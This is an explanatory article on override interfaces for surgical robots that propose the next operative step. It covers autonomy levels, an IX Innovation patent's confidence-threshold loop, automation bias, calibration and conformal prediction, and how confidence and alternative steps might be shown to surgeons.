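# Clinician override interfaces for surgical robots that propose the next step

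## Surgical robots that propose the next step, and who decides

A clinician override interface is the part of a surgical robot that shows the surgeon what the robot is about to do and lets the surgeon use buttons, pedals or spoken commands to let it go ahead, stop it, change its plan or take back the instruments. Few robots in hospitals need such an interface today, because few of them choose what to do next. But laboratories and patent holders are working on robots that predict the next step of an operation and propose to carry it out.

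The usual surgical robot is a remote-controlled tool. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from a camera inside the patient, and moves the instruments with hand controls. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* likewise says that the surgeon moves the instruments with the help of a computer, through one or more tiny incisions. Engineers call the arrangement leader–follower. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) explains that the surgeon's hands lead and a set of mechanical arms beside the patient, usually three or four, follows. Software filters out tremor and scales the movement, and some newer systems let the surgeon feel part of the force at the instrument.

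Some robots for bone and brain surgery, such as Mako (knees and hips), Mazor (spine) and ROSA (brain), can also guide an instrument along a path or keep it inside a virtual boundary. Both are set before the cutting starts, so the robot has nothing to choose during the operation.

In console surgery, the surgeon who decides to place a clip also places it. A robot that predicts the next step separates the decision from the movement. Its software produces a *proposal*, the next step that the robot plans to take or recommends, before anyone carries it out. The surgeon can *accept* the proposal (let it run), *reject* it (refuse it) or *alter* it (change it and let the changed version run). Once the robot has begun to move, a person can also take control from it, which is called *takeover*. Rejection, alteration and takeover are all forms of *override*, because in each the clinician's decision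 replaces the robot's.

A designer also has to decide what the robot does when the surgeon doesn't respond. In *consent mode*, the robot stays still until the surgeon accepts the proposed step. In *veto mode*, it announces the step and proceeds unless someone stops it. Both modes can use the same screen and buttons, but the surgeon's job is very different in each.

### What counts as a step

Removal of the gallbladder, or cholecystectomy, is the standard example in this field. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 a year, and the operation follows much the same order each time. Cholec80, a collection of 80 recorded gallbladder removals on which researchers train recognition software, divides it into seven phases:

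1. preparation
2. dissection of Calot's triangle, the small area where the duct and the artery of the gallbladder run
3. clipping and cutting of that duct and that artery
4. dissection of the gallbladder from the liver
5. packing of the gallbladder into a bag
6. cleaning and sealing of bleeding points
7. retraction, in which the surgeon pulls the bag out

Each phase consists of steps, which in the third phase include clipping the duct, cutting between the clips, and then doing the same to the artery. Each step consists of single actions, such as opening the jaws of the clip applier, sliding them around the duct, closing them, and withdrawing. Existing software for surgical video works at all of these levels, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes recent models that recognize several levels at once.

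The size of each proposed step determines how often the surgeon has to respond and how much each approval covers. SRT-H, a research robot from Johns Hopkins University, performed a sequence of 17 tasks on gallbladders outside the body. If it had to ask for approval before each task, it would stop 17 times. Asking once per phase would mean far fewer stops, but a single approval in the third phase would cover both placing the clips and making the cut, which cannot be undone.

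### Levels of autonomy

In 2017, the roboticist Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues set out what is now the common scale of autonomy for surgical robots, which has six levels. The table lists these levels and adds where the surgeon answers.

| Level | Name | Who chooses the step and who carries it out | The surgeon's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does both | None needed |
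| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon does both; the robot steadies, guides or limits the movement | None needed |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses and starts a task; the robot carries it out | Start, stop, take over |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot draws up one or more plans; the surgeon selects or approves one; the robot carries it out | Accept, reject or alter, usually in consent mode |
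| 4 | High autonomy | The robot chooses and acts; a surgeon supervises | Reject or take over, usually in veto mode |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot does both without a surgeon | None |

So the three controls belong mainly at level 3. Below it, the robot makes no proposal for the surgeon to answer, and at level 4 the surgeon's role shrinks to stopping the robot. The levels also separate performing tasks from making decisions, two abilities that the word "autonomous" is loosely used to cover. In a set of slides on its device programs, the FDA describes autonomous medical devices as those that can perform certain tasks *or* make decisions with little or no human intervention. A level 2 robot performs tasks without deciding anything, while a level 3 robot makes a plan but has to wait for the surgeon's answer before acting on it.

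Yang, Kang and colleagues, a group of more than thirty engineers and surgeons, expect progress at Level 3. In their perspective article *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026), they recommend that, for operations inside blood vessels, the software propose a plan for one subtask, the clinician review and approve it, and the robot then carry it out under close supervision. In removing a clot from the brain, steering through the vessels is the hard part and the best candidate for automation, while local staff can learn to gain access to the vessel with modest training. They are more cautious about keyhole surgery in the abdomen, because soft tissue deforms and differs from patient to patient, and the software relies mainly on the camera picture. There too, they expect robots in the near future to perform subtasks that a surgeon has approved. These views are expert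 opinion, and nobody has yet compared such a robot with ordinary surgery in patients.

### One complete loop, from a patent

US patent 11,389,248, which the Seattle company IX Innovation obtained in July 2022, describes a full design for the exchange between robot and surgeon. Inventors can get a patent without building or testing the machine, so the numbers in this one are illustrative examples rather than test results.

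*Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022) begins with a robot that only watches. While a surgeon operates, the software predicts the next action, including the choice of tool and its path and speed in three dimensions. Cameras and sensors in the tools record what the surgeon does, and the software compares this with its prediction and updates its model. In the inventors' example, the software predicts that the surgeon will drive a screw into a vertebra at right angles to the surface. If the surgeon inserts it at 75 degrees, the prediction counts as wrong. Predictions are thus judged mainly against what that surgeon did, although the inventors also allow for a reviewer who marks what the surgeon should have done.

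Once the model has learned enough, the robot can operate, and the loop runs as follows.

1. The software loads a profile of the surgeon and lists at least the next three actions. In the inventors' spinal fusion example these are to find the vertebrae on the images, to find the incision sites, and to widen the incisions with larger and larger dilators until they measure 1.5 inches.
2. For the next action it computes a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 that the system attaches to its own prediction.
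3. It compares the score with a threshold, for which the inventors give 0.7 as an example.
4. If the score falls short, the robot leaves the step alone and prompts the surgeon, by sound, light or vibration, to take control. The surgeon either does the step by hand and later gives control back, or tells the robot that its choice was right and that it should continue.
5. If the score clears the threshold, the robot announces the step in speech, text or pictures, for instance with a short animation of the screw going in. The surgeon can let it run, delay it to look more closely, or take control.
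6. The robot carries out the step, checks the patient's vital signs and the position of the tools, stores the data and moves on. If the surgeon stepped in, the software draws up a new list first.

The threshold determines whether a step goes to the surgeon, and the inventors do not fix its value. They mention 0.7, 90% and 97%. In their worked example, the dilator step scores 94%, which is below the 97% threshold, so it goes to the surgeon. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would have announced the same step and gone ahead.

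The two branches also differ in what happens if the surgeon does nothing. Below the threshold, the robot needs a person to act or approve the step, which is consent mode. Above it, the flow chart for the whole operation has the robot perform the action unless the surgeon intervenes, which is veto mode. The description does not specify how long the surgeon has to react. The announcement does not appear in the patent's 20 claims, which define what the owner can stop others from copying. Several claims have the robot perform the step when the score is high enough, so a robot could meet all the requirements of those claims without announcing anything.

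Roh and colleagues use "override" in nearly the opposite of its usual sense. In their text, the surgeon overrides the robot's confidence score. When the robot holds back because the score is low, the surgeon accepts its plan and tells it to proceed.

A separate flow chart, for the confidence check and the announcement, includes a check on whether the next action is safe. This is nominally the job of the software's "safety module", but in the examples the surgeon does it, by noticing that the chosen alignment of a screw could press on the spinal cord. In one sentence, an action can count as safe if it goes against the surgeon's judgment, but "safe" is presumably a slip for "unsafe". The inventors also describe an action that scores 98% and passes the 97% threshold, but that the surgeon considers dangerous, and only the surgeon's intervention prevents harm.

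The software can predict several actions at once, whether simultaneous or in sequence, up to the whole remainder of the operation. The description of this loop includes one score for the next action, but no alternatives for the same moment and no probabilities for them. It also includes no control for altering a step, so a surgeon who wants the same screw at a different angle has to take over, place it and hand control back. The inventors also leave the size of a step open, saying that each dilator may count as its own action, or all of them together as one.

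Some variants give the robot more control. In one, the surgeon's controls are disabled while the robot works and are enabled only when the surgeon asks for control and the robot can safely stop its current step. In another, the robot monitors the surgeon for tremor and requests that the surgeon hand over control. In a third, the robot finishes a step by itself after it detects what the patent calls "adverse physician input". The inventors also treat a falling rate of intervention as a goal of training, with 95% to 99% of planned steps running without the surgeon. Fewer interventions may mean that the robot has improved or that the surgeon has stopped looking.

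### Two ways of failing to object

Psychologists who study pilots and other users of automated equipment have names for this kind of lapse. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. *Automation complacency* means not watching an automated system closely enough to catch its failures.

In gallbladder removal, surgeons dread clipping and cutting the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, instead of the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. Suppose a robot proposes clipping the wrong duct and gives that proposal a score of 0.98. A surgeon who sees that the anatomy looks odd but accepts anyway shows automation bias. So does one who takes the absence of a warning beep to mean that all is well, and in the IX Innovation design a high score keeps the prompt from sounding.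 A surgeon who has stopped studying the screen because the last forty proposals were fine shows complacency.

In consent mode, a distracted surgeon only delays the operation, because the robot stays still until the surgeon accepts the proposed step. The pause gives no protection if the surgeon accepts out of habit. In veto mode, the robot will cut if the surgeon is too distracted to stop it.

### Where things stand in late 2026

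In hospitals, surgeons still perform the operations. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) describes the latest da Vinci, the market-leading console robot, as a more capable tool, not an independent operator. Its maker, Intuitive, gained European clearance in September for instruments that let the surgeon feel force. On 17 November, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared Hugo, its own console robot, for general surgery, including gallbladder removal.

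According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a secondary source on regulation, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots operate at level 1, 6% have reached level 3, and none operate at level 4 or 5. The percentages appear to cover clearances up to 2023, so they may exclude newer robots. A robot can also count as level 3 by following a plan the surgeon approved beforehand, without any exchange between them during the operation.

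A search of trade news up to late November 2026 found no cleared robot that proposes the next operative step and waits for an answer, though a search of the FDA's own databases would be stronger evidence. The closest system in clinical use may be Ion, Intuitive's robot for examining the lungs, which maps a route through the airways and displays it. Yang and colleagues note that the person at the controls still makes nearly all the clinical decisions.

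Robots that act on their own choices exist in laboratories. SRT-H completed its 17 tasks on all eight of the gallbladders it worked on, according to Nordqvist, but the organs were not inside a living patient, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Another research robot, STAR, has sewn pig intestine, and a third has steered a needle to targets in living lung tissue. Robots used in animal surgery may have no autonomy at all. Humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego removed gallbladders from live pigs, but a surgeon at a console controlled every movement, according to *Робот-хірург більше не фантастика*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo.

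Research on robots that assist a surgeon is even further from clinical use. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies in which an autonomous robot helped a person operate. About 62% used phantoms (artificial models of the body), 19% used simulation and 19% used tissue outside the body. They selected studies that used these methods, which partly explains the absence of patients, but they also conclude that most of the technology remains preclinical. In about 70% of the studies the robot guided the camera, where a poor choice can spoil the surgeon's view but seldom injures anyone. One system with a robotic gripper, tested on a phantom, varied its speed with the software's confidence. This is a more gradual use of the confidence score than in the patent, where the score determines whether the system announces a step or hands it over.

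Regulators have started to prepare for surgical robots with more autonomy. Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance in September 2026 on what makers of surgical robots should submit before sale. The agency also scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on the benefits and risks of robotic devices that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely.

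## How the robot predicts the next step and scores its confidence

A score such as 0.98 for clipping the wrong duct comes from a statistical model trained on recordings of earlier operations. The model uses the robot's sensor data to assign a probability to each candidate next step. Researchers have tested the surgical models on recorded operations and in a simulator, but no study described here used a prediction to move an instrument inside a patient. Most methods for deciding when to ask a person come from work with robots that sort toy food and move cups.

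### From camera and instruments to a list of candidates

During an operation, a console robot records video from the camera inside the patient, the position and movement of each instrument from sensors in the arms, and events such as a change of instrument. In *Autonomous Temporal Understanding and State Estimation during Robot-Assisted Surgery*, doctoral research with colleagues at Intuitive, Qin (2022) found that combining these data made recognition of the current step more accurate. One of the resulting models, daVinciNet, also uses the sequence of steps so far. From data sampled ten times a second, it predicts where the instruments will move and which step the operation will have reached one second later.

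Past steps help the model predict the next one. After two clips on a duct, for example, a cut is likely. Recognizing the larger task also shortens the list of possible next steps. In Qin's hernia repairs, closing the lining of the abdomen has its own small set of actions. But the software has to recognize the past steps itself, and if it misses a clip, its next prediction may be wrong.

People don't fully agree on what a recording shows either. In one of Qin's datasets, which covers ultrasound scanning with a surgical robot, different annotators' labels matched 94.2% of the time on average. That is roughly the highest score any model can get against such labels.

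### A next-action study on 50 gallbladder videos

Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025), in *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, tested how far ahead such predictions remain accurate. They used CholecT50, a set of 50 videos of gallbladder removals in patients. Annotators labeled every action with an instrument, a verb and a target, such as "grasper, retract, gallbladder", using 100 combinations in all. A frame can show anywhere from zero to three actions, because several instruments can work at once. The researchers trained their model on 40 videos and tested it on the other ten, which contain nearly 22,000 frames at one frame per second.

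An image network reduces each frame to 1,024 numbers, and another network uses them to recognize the current action. A network built like the language model GPT-2 predicts the action in the next frame from the last 20 frames, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. It outputs a score for each of the 100 combinations.

The researchers report accuracy as *mean average precision*. For each action, they rank all the frames by the model's score for that action, then check how close to the top the frames that really show the action are. A perfect ranking earns 100%, and the final figure is the average over all actions. Because this isn't the share of predictions that were correct, 34.6% doesn't mean that the model was right about one time in three.

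| How the model learned | Current action | 1 second ahead | 5 seconds ahead | 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By imitating the recorded surgeons | 34.6% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| By trial and error on the videos | 33.2% | 22.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| By trial and error in a learned simulation of the operation | 33.1% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

The imitating model loses only about an eighth of its accuracy when it predicts ten seconds ahead instead of one. This is probably partly because surgeons are often still doing the same thing a few seconds later, so a model can do fairly well by predicting no change. Ten seconds is also a short horizon for a robot meant to propose a whole step. The model is already weak at recognizing the present. One second ahead, it scores 88.2% for the instrument, 68.1% for the verb and 52.5% for the target, which is the most important of the three when the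 verb is "clip".

Boels and colleagues add that their models probably overfit, learning the peculiarities of a small number of videos, and that the results may not carry over to other operations.

Newer work uses general vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. In an example from *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), the model ranks vessel clipping as the most probable next action in a gallbladder removal, followed by aspiration (sucking away fluid) and dissection, with a written reason for each. This is closer to a proposal that a surgeon could read and answer. However, the model describes clipping as a stage in securing the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the duct and artery entering the gallbladder. Surgeons are supposed to have that view before placing any clip, so the explanation has the order backwards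 even though it is fluently written.

### What surgeons usually do, and what this patient needs

A model trained on recordings learns what surgeons tend to do next in similar scenes. In most patients that is also the right step, but it can be wrong when the anatomy is unusual. If the common bile duct lies where the gallbladder's own duct normally runs, the image may resemble hundreds of scenes in which the surgeon went on to clip, and the model will give clipping a high score.

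Conversely, a step can score low because there are several good ways to continue. If half of all surgeons would free more tissue at this point and half would clip, a good model gives each step about 0.5. The low score reflects differences in surgeons' habits, and either step may be safe.

The scoring of these models has the same limitation. Boels and colleagues suggest that their trial-and-error models did badly partly because the test scores predictions by how closely they match the recorded surgeon, which penalizes valid alternatives. They may be right, but they also rewarded those models for resembling the surgeon during training, so poor training could explain the result equally well, and they list it as a possible cause. They don't report having surgeons judge the predictions that differed from the recording. Settling the question would require data on patient outcomes, and they name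 the lack of such data as a limitation.

On the override interface, even a perfectly accurate score of 0.9 from such a model means only that surgeons in similar recordings took this step nine times out of ten, not that the step has a 90% chance of being safe.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely confidence scores match how often the predictions are right. In a well-calibrated system, nine out of ten proposals that score 0.9 are correct. Mean average precision doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave the 34.6% unchanged.

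The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Engineers sort the predictions into groups with similar scores, take the gap between average score and share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in group g − average score in group g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in a group and N is the total. Take an invented robot that has made 1,000 proposals:

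| Average score | Proposals | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **0.78** | | **0.080** |

An error of 0.08 can matter in practice. In the top group, the scores imply 30 wrong proposals out of 600, but the robot makes 90. A surgeon is also least likely to question the proposals in this group, and a robot in veto mode would carry them out unless stopped.

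A low calibration error isn't enough either. If this robot gave every proposal a score of 0.78, its calibration error would be zero, but the score wouldn't distinguish good proposals from bad ones. The scores can also be far off for one group of patients even when the average error is low.

Engineers can correct confidence scores after training. In temperature scaling, for example, they divide the model's raw outputs by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which moderates overconfident scores. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* that such corrections come without firm guarantees. The corrections also depend on new cases resembling those the engineers already have. A network may still produce a high score for a scene unlike any in its training data, because it has to divide its probability among the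 actions it has learned.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Training pushes the models towards the same answer in scenes that the data cover, but not in other scenes, where their answers diverge. A wide spread between their answers is therefore a sign that the robot is in a scene its training data didn't cover.

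In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several models to insert a needle into a practice pad in a simulator. The models learned from about 100 demonstrations generated by a program with access to the exact positions of the needle and pad. Each model takes in the camera picture and the position of the robot arm, and predicts the next eight small movements. The robot follows the average of the predictions for four movements, and then the models predict again. The researchers first recorded how much the predictions differ in ordinary runs. If they differ significantly more than that, the system is meant to hand control back to the surgeon.

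They then disturbed the task. When they put the camera at a bad angle, the detector raised the alarm throughout. When they moved the pad before the needle went in, it often raised no alarm, which was reasonable because the training data contained many pad positions and the robot followed the pad. In the most worrying test, the needle fell at time step 8, and the detector didn't flag it until step 30. Empleo and colleagues think the picture changed too little because the gripper or the pad already hid most of the needle. Disagreement tracked how strange the picture looked, so the detector can be slow to flag a serious failure that looks almost normal.

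The delay may be longer in practice. The researchers based the alarm on the highest disagreement among 12 runs at each moment, so step 30 isn't the typical delay of a single run. They also let the robot continue after each alarm to see what it would do, so they didn't test a handover to a surgeon.

Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. If one model would steer left around an obstacle and another would steer right, both may be correct even though the spread between their predictions is large. A robot that followed the average of the two would head for the obstacle. Agreement doesn't prove safety either, because models that learned from the same recordings can make the same mistake.

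### Prediction sets with a stated hit rate

Instead of one proposal with a score, the software can produce a *prediction set*, a short list of possible next steps that contains the right one at a stated rate. The method for building it is called *conformal prediction*, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. For a rate of 90%, it goes like this:

1. Engineers take cases that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them, and a surgeon marks the right next step in each.
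2. For each case they take the score that the model gave the right step and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the 99 results from small to large and pick the 90th. The general rule for N cases and an allowed error rate ε is to pick number (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Suppose the 90th result is 0.80.
4. In a new case, the list includes every step with a score of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

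If the model now gives 0.55 to clipping, 0.30 to further dissection and 0.10 to rinsing, the list consists of clipping and dissection.

The guarantee follows from ranking the results. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of landing among the first 90, and whenever it does, the right step is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists are then longer.

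But the 90% is an average. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that such guarantees hold across all calibration and test cases, not for a specific one. Suppose nine out of ten patients have ordinary anatomy and the list contains the right step in 94% of their cases. The list could then miss the right step in 46% of the remaining patients' cases and still contain it in 90% of cases overall.

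The guarantee also requires new cases to be of the same kind as the calibration cases. If a hospital calibrates the software on planned operations and then uses it on emergency patients with inflamed gallbladders, the new results will tend to rank near the top, and the list will omit the right step more than 10% of the time. A different camera or a surgeon with other habits could have the same effect. The method provides no estimate of how far the error rate will exceed 10% in such cases.

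Sangalli and colleagues believe they were the first to apply conformal prediction to surgical guidance. Their model uses videos of pituitary surgery to predict the direction and distance an instrument will move over the next eight frames. They calibrated it on six patients and tested it on four others. With a target of 60%, the predicted range contained the true direction 59.7% of the time, but the range was 78.5 degrees wide. A 70% target required a range of about 112 degrees.

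When the researchers required both direction and distance to fall within their ranges, the rate dropped to 31%, because either could miss. A correction brought it back up to 59%, but widened the direction range to about 170 degrees, nearly half a circle, which is too wide to be of much use to a surgeon. Six patients are also a small sample for setting a cut-off. Frames from one operation resemble each other, so thousands of frames from six people provide far less information about the next patient than the same number from hundreds of people would. The researchers drew the calibration and test patients from the same collection, so they did not test the effect of a new hospital.

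### Robots that ask when the list is too long

The robot can use the length of the list to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a planner for household robots that works this way. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the language model scores all five. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, then shortens the list. The robot carries out the option if only one remains and asks the person to choose if there are more.

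In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo arrived at the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and the arm sometimes failed to carry out a good one. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model whose scores were biased toward some answer letters, the share of right plans stayed at 87% but the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of trials, as the theory predicts.

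KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers the robot's questions correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a question about bowls but doubtful in surgery, where automation bias would affect the clinician's answers too.

The original design also assumed that the robot can carry out whatever plan is chosen. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model score descriptions of the outcomes, along with the option "none of the above". If only one movement remains after scoring, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks the person a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by hand. When unsure, a surgical robot using this method would either ask a question that the surgeon can answer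 in a word or ask the surgeon to take over the instruments.

Yuan and colleagues also compared their method with one in which the robot asked for help whenever several models' predictions differed. In a task that involved fitting a block into a hole, a person had to intervene in 26% of time steps with that method and 5% with theirs. Much of the difference in predictions was between movements that would all have worked. The experiments were small, with 80 calibration cases and 40 test trials.

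*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the threshold on whole tasks instead of single steps. The software estimates how far the robot's next movement is likely to be from an expert's, and requests help if the estimate is above the threshold. The researchers try many thresholds on a set of practice tasks and count the failures with each. They keep only those with so few failures that the true failure rate is very unlikely to exceed the limit, then choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

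In simulated household tasks, success rates reached the target in 11 of 12 settings and fell just short in the other (78.9% for a target of 80%). Depending on the robot model, the software asked for help at 20.8% to 49.0% of decision points on average. With one model, the new method succeeded in 72.0% of tasks, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often but at random and 62.8% when it had no help, so the choice of when to ask mattered. The "expert" was another computer program, so the study did not test how a person would cope with so many questions.

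This method would be hard to use in surgery. Liu and colleagues compared thresholds by resetting the scene and rerunning the same task with each value, which is easy in a simulator but can't be done with a patient. Their targets were also low, between 35% and 80%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in no more than 1% of operations, engineers would need 299 operations without a failure, just to test one threshold fixed in advance. They would have to repeat the test after each update, because Liu and colleagues found that new corrections in the robot's memory change its behaviour, so the old threshold may no longer hold.

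### When a question is worth its cost

A hit rate treats all errors alike, though a misplaced suction tube and a cut bile duct are very different errors. A designer can take this into account by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a question. Let p be the probability that the proposal is right. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If the surgeon would catch any error, asking avoids this loss and costs one interruption. So the robot should ask when

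(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

or, in terms of a threshold, when p is below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

By the same formula, setting a robot to ask whenever its confidence is below a threshold t means treating an error as 1 / (1 − t) times as bad as a question.

| Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

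The first three thresholds come from the IX Innovation patent. If a question takes the team 20 seconds, a threshold of 0.7 treats a wrong step as no worse than a delay of about 67 seconds. That threshold may be right for rinsing or moving the camera, but it is far too low for clipping and cutting a duct, where a wrong cut can mean another major operation. With a single threshold for the whole operation, the robot will either interrupt the surgeon over minor steps or let dangerous ones through, so it makes more sense to set a threshold for each kind of step.

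The rule works only if p is calibrated. In the invented example above, proposals with a score of 0.95 were right 85% of the time. If an error is as bad as ten questions, the score implies an expected loss of half a question, so the robot goes ahead. The actual expected loss is one and a half questions, so it should have asked. High thresholds are also hard to verify. It would take about 3,000 proposals in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that proposals scored around 0.999 are right at least 99.9% of the time.

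The confidence threshold below which the robot asks also depends on how often the surgeon catches a wrong proposal. If the surgeon catches only half of them, each question prevents half as much harm, and if an error is as bad as ten questions, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the formula, the robot then asks less often, even though errors are as harmful as before. For a step that cannot be undone, a designer should treat this as a reason to find a better safeguard than a question.

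### Small error rates over many steps

An operation may be likely to fail even when each step has a high confidence score. If a robot carries out 17 steps, as SRT-H did, and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. At 99% per step, it is 84%. For the whole sequence to have a 95% chance of success, each step needs a chance of about 99.7%.

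Real errors are rarely independent. Up to 95% of operations could be error-free if the errors all occur in the same few difficult patients, but only 15% would be if the errors are spread out so that no operation has more than one. Reliability therefore has to be measured on whole operations, because it can't be calculated from the reliability of single steps.

To deal with this, Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on whole sequences. They gave each practice sequence the score of its weakest step and set the cut-off from those scores, so that the guarantee covers all the steps together. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also uses the worst step of each mission, and it trains the language model itself with conformal prediction in mind. Using the worst step lowers the cut-off, so the lists are longer and the robot asks more questions. When KnowNo sorted three toy food items with a target of only 75%, it asked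 for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A sequence of 17 steps has more chances of containing a weak step than this task does.

SRT-H completed all eight of its sequences, which suggests that it did better than 95% per step. At 95% per step, a robot would have a 42% chance of completing each sequence and would complete eight in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. But eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true completion rate of about 69%, at which nearly one operation in three would fail.

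## Showing the alternatives and their probabilities to the surgeon

When a robot proposes a step, its software usually has several candidates and a confidence score for each. The designer decides how much of this the surgeon sees. The screen can show one proposal or several, and can show confidence as a number, a band, a colour or a word.

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of pilots in a flight simulator, clinicians diagnosing skin photographs, and paid volunteers labelling pictures and sentences. A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none in which surgeons at a robot console saw confidence scores or prediction sets. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery* that researchers have given comparatively little thought to how surgeons can oversee increasingly autonomous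 systems.

### One decision on three screens

Suppose a robot has reached the gallbladder's duct. Its software assigns a probability of 0.55 to clipping the duct, 0.35 to freeing more tissue first, and 0.10 to pausing for an X-ray of the bile ducts. The table shows this decision in three formats. The prediction set uses the 0.20 cut-off from the earlier example.

| Display | What the surgeon sees | What the display hides |
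|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | Clip the duct, 55% | What makes up the other 45% |
| Ranked list | All three steps with their scores | How much harm each step would do if it were wrong |
| Prediction set | Clip the duct; free more tissue | The X-ray, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.35 |

A surgeon can read a single proposal at a glance and compare it with the tissue. But if the screen shows only that proposal and its probability, say 55%, the surgeon can't tell whether the other 45% belongs to one strong alternative or to twenty minor variations on the same step. If the designer leaves out the probability too, the surgeon can't tell a 55% proposal from a 98% one.

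The prediction set shows the surgeon that there is more than one reasonable way to continue. However, scores of 0.79 and 0.21 would produce the same two-item list. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set gives no measure of how credible each item is, so people must find their own way to choose between them. They also found published papers that describe the stated hit rate as "personalized", although it is an average over many cases. A surgeon who sees "90%" on a screen could easily make the same mistake.

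The ranked list shows the most information, but the most probable step isn't always the best one. Suppose clipping too early does 100 units of harm, needless dissection 1 and an unnecessary X-ray 5. If the scores are calibrated, multiplying each harm by the chance that the step is wrong gives an expected harm of 0.45 × 100 = 45 units for clipping, 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for more dissection, and 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 for the X-ray. The list puts the step with the highest expected harm at the top. Hullman and colleagues make the same point with the example of a doctor who follows up a possible melanoma even though a harmless condition is more likely.

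One remedy is to show the risk next to the probability. *Integrated AI-Powered Adaptive Robotic Surgery System* (2025), a US patent application, describes a console that presents several suggested pathways, each with its complication risk, expected duration and distance from anatomical danger zones. The surgeon selects or overrides them by voice, gesture or gaze. But software would need data on patient outcomes to predict the complication risk.

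### Experiments with lists and prediction sets

The largest test with clinicians supports showing the alternatives. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions. The participants chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from software. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the software's probability for each diagnosis, but didn't improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant.

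The single figure failed partly because it can't distinguish between seven diagnoses, though it might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy. A robot that displays "risk of injury: 12%" would leave the surgeon in a similar position, knowing that something may be wrong but not what to do instead.

The full list took little time to use. Participants averaged 5.6 seconds without help and 4.6 seconds with the list, though by then they had already seen the images once. A third display, which retrieved similar photographs with known diagnoses, took 16.5 seconds and did not improve accuracy, and participants looked at fewer of its photographs as the test went on. If a robot justified each proposal with clips from past operations, surgeons might likewise take longer, decide no more accurately, and watch fewer of the clips over time.

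The order of the list also affected whether participants kept their own diagnosis. Those who disagreed with the software's top diagnosis mostly kept their own only if the software ranked it second or third. In the gallbladder example, a surgeon who was already considering an X-ray might drop the idea after seeing it ranked last, with a probability of 0.10.

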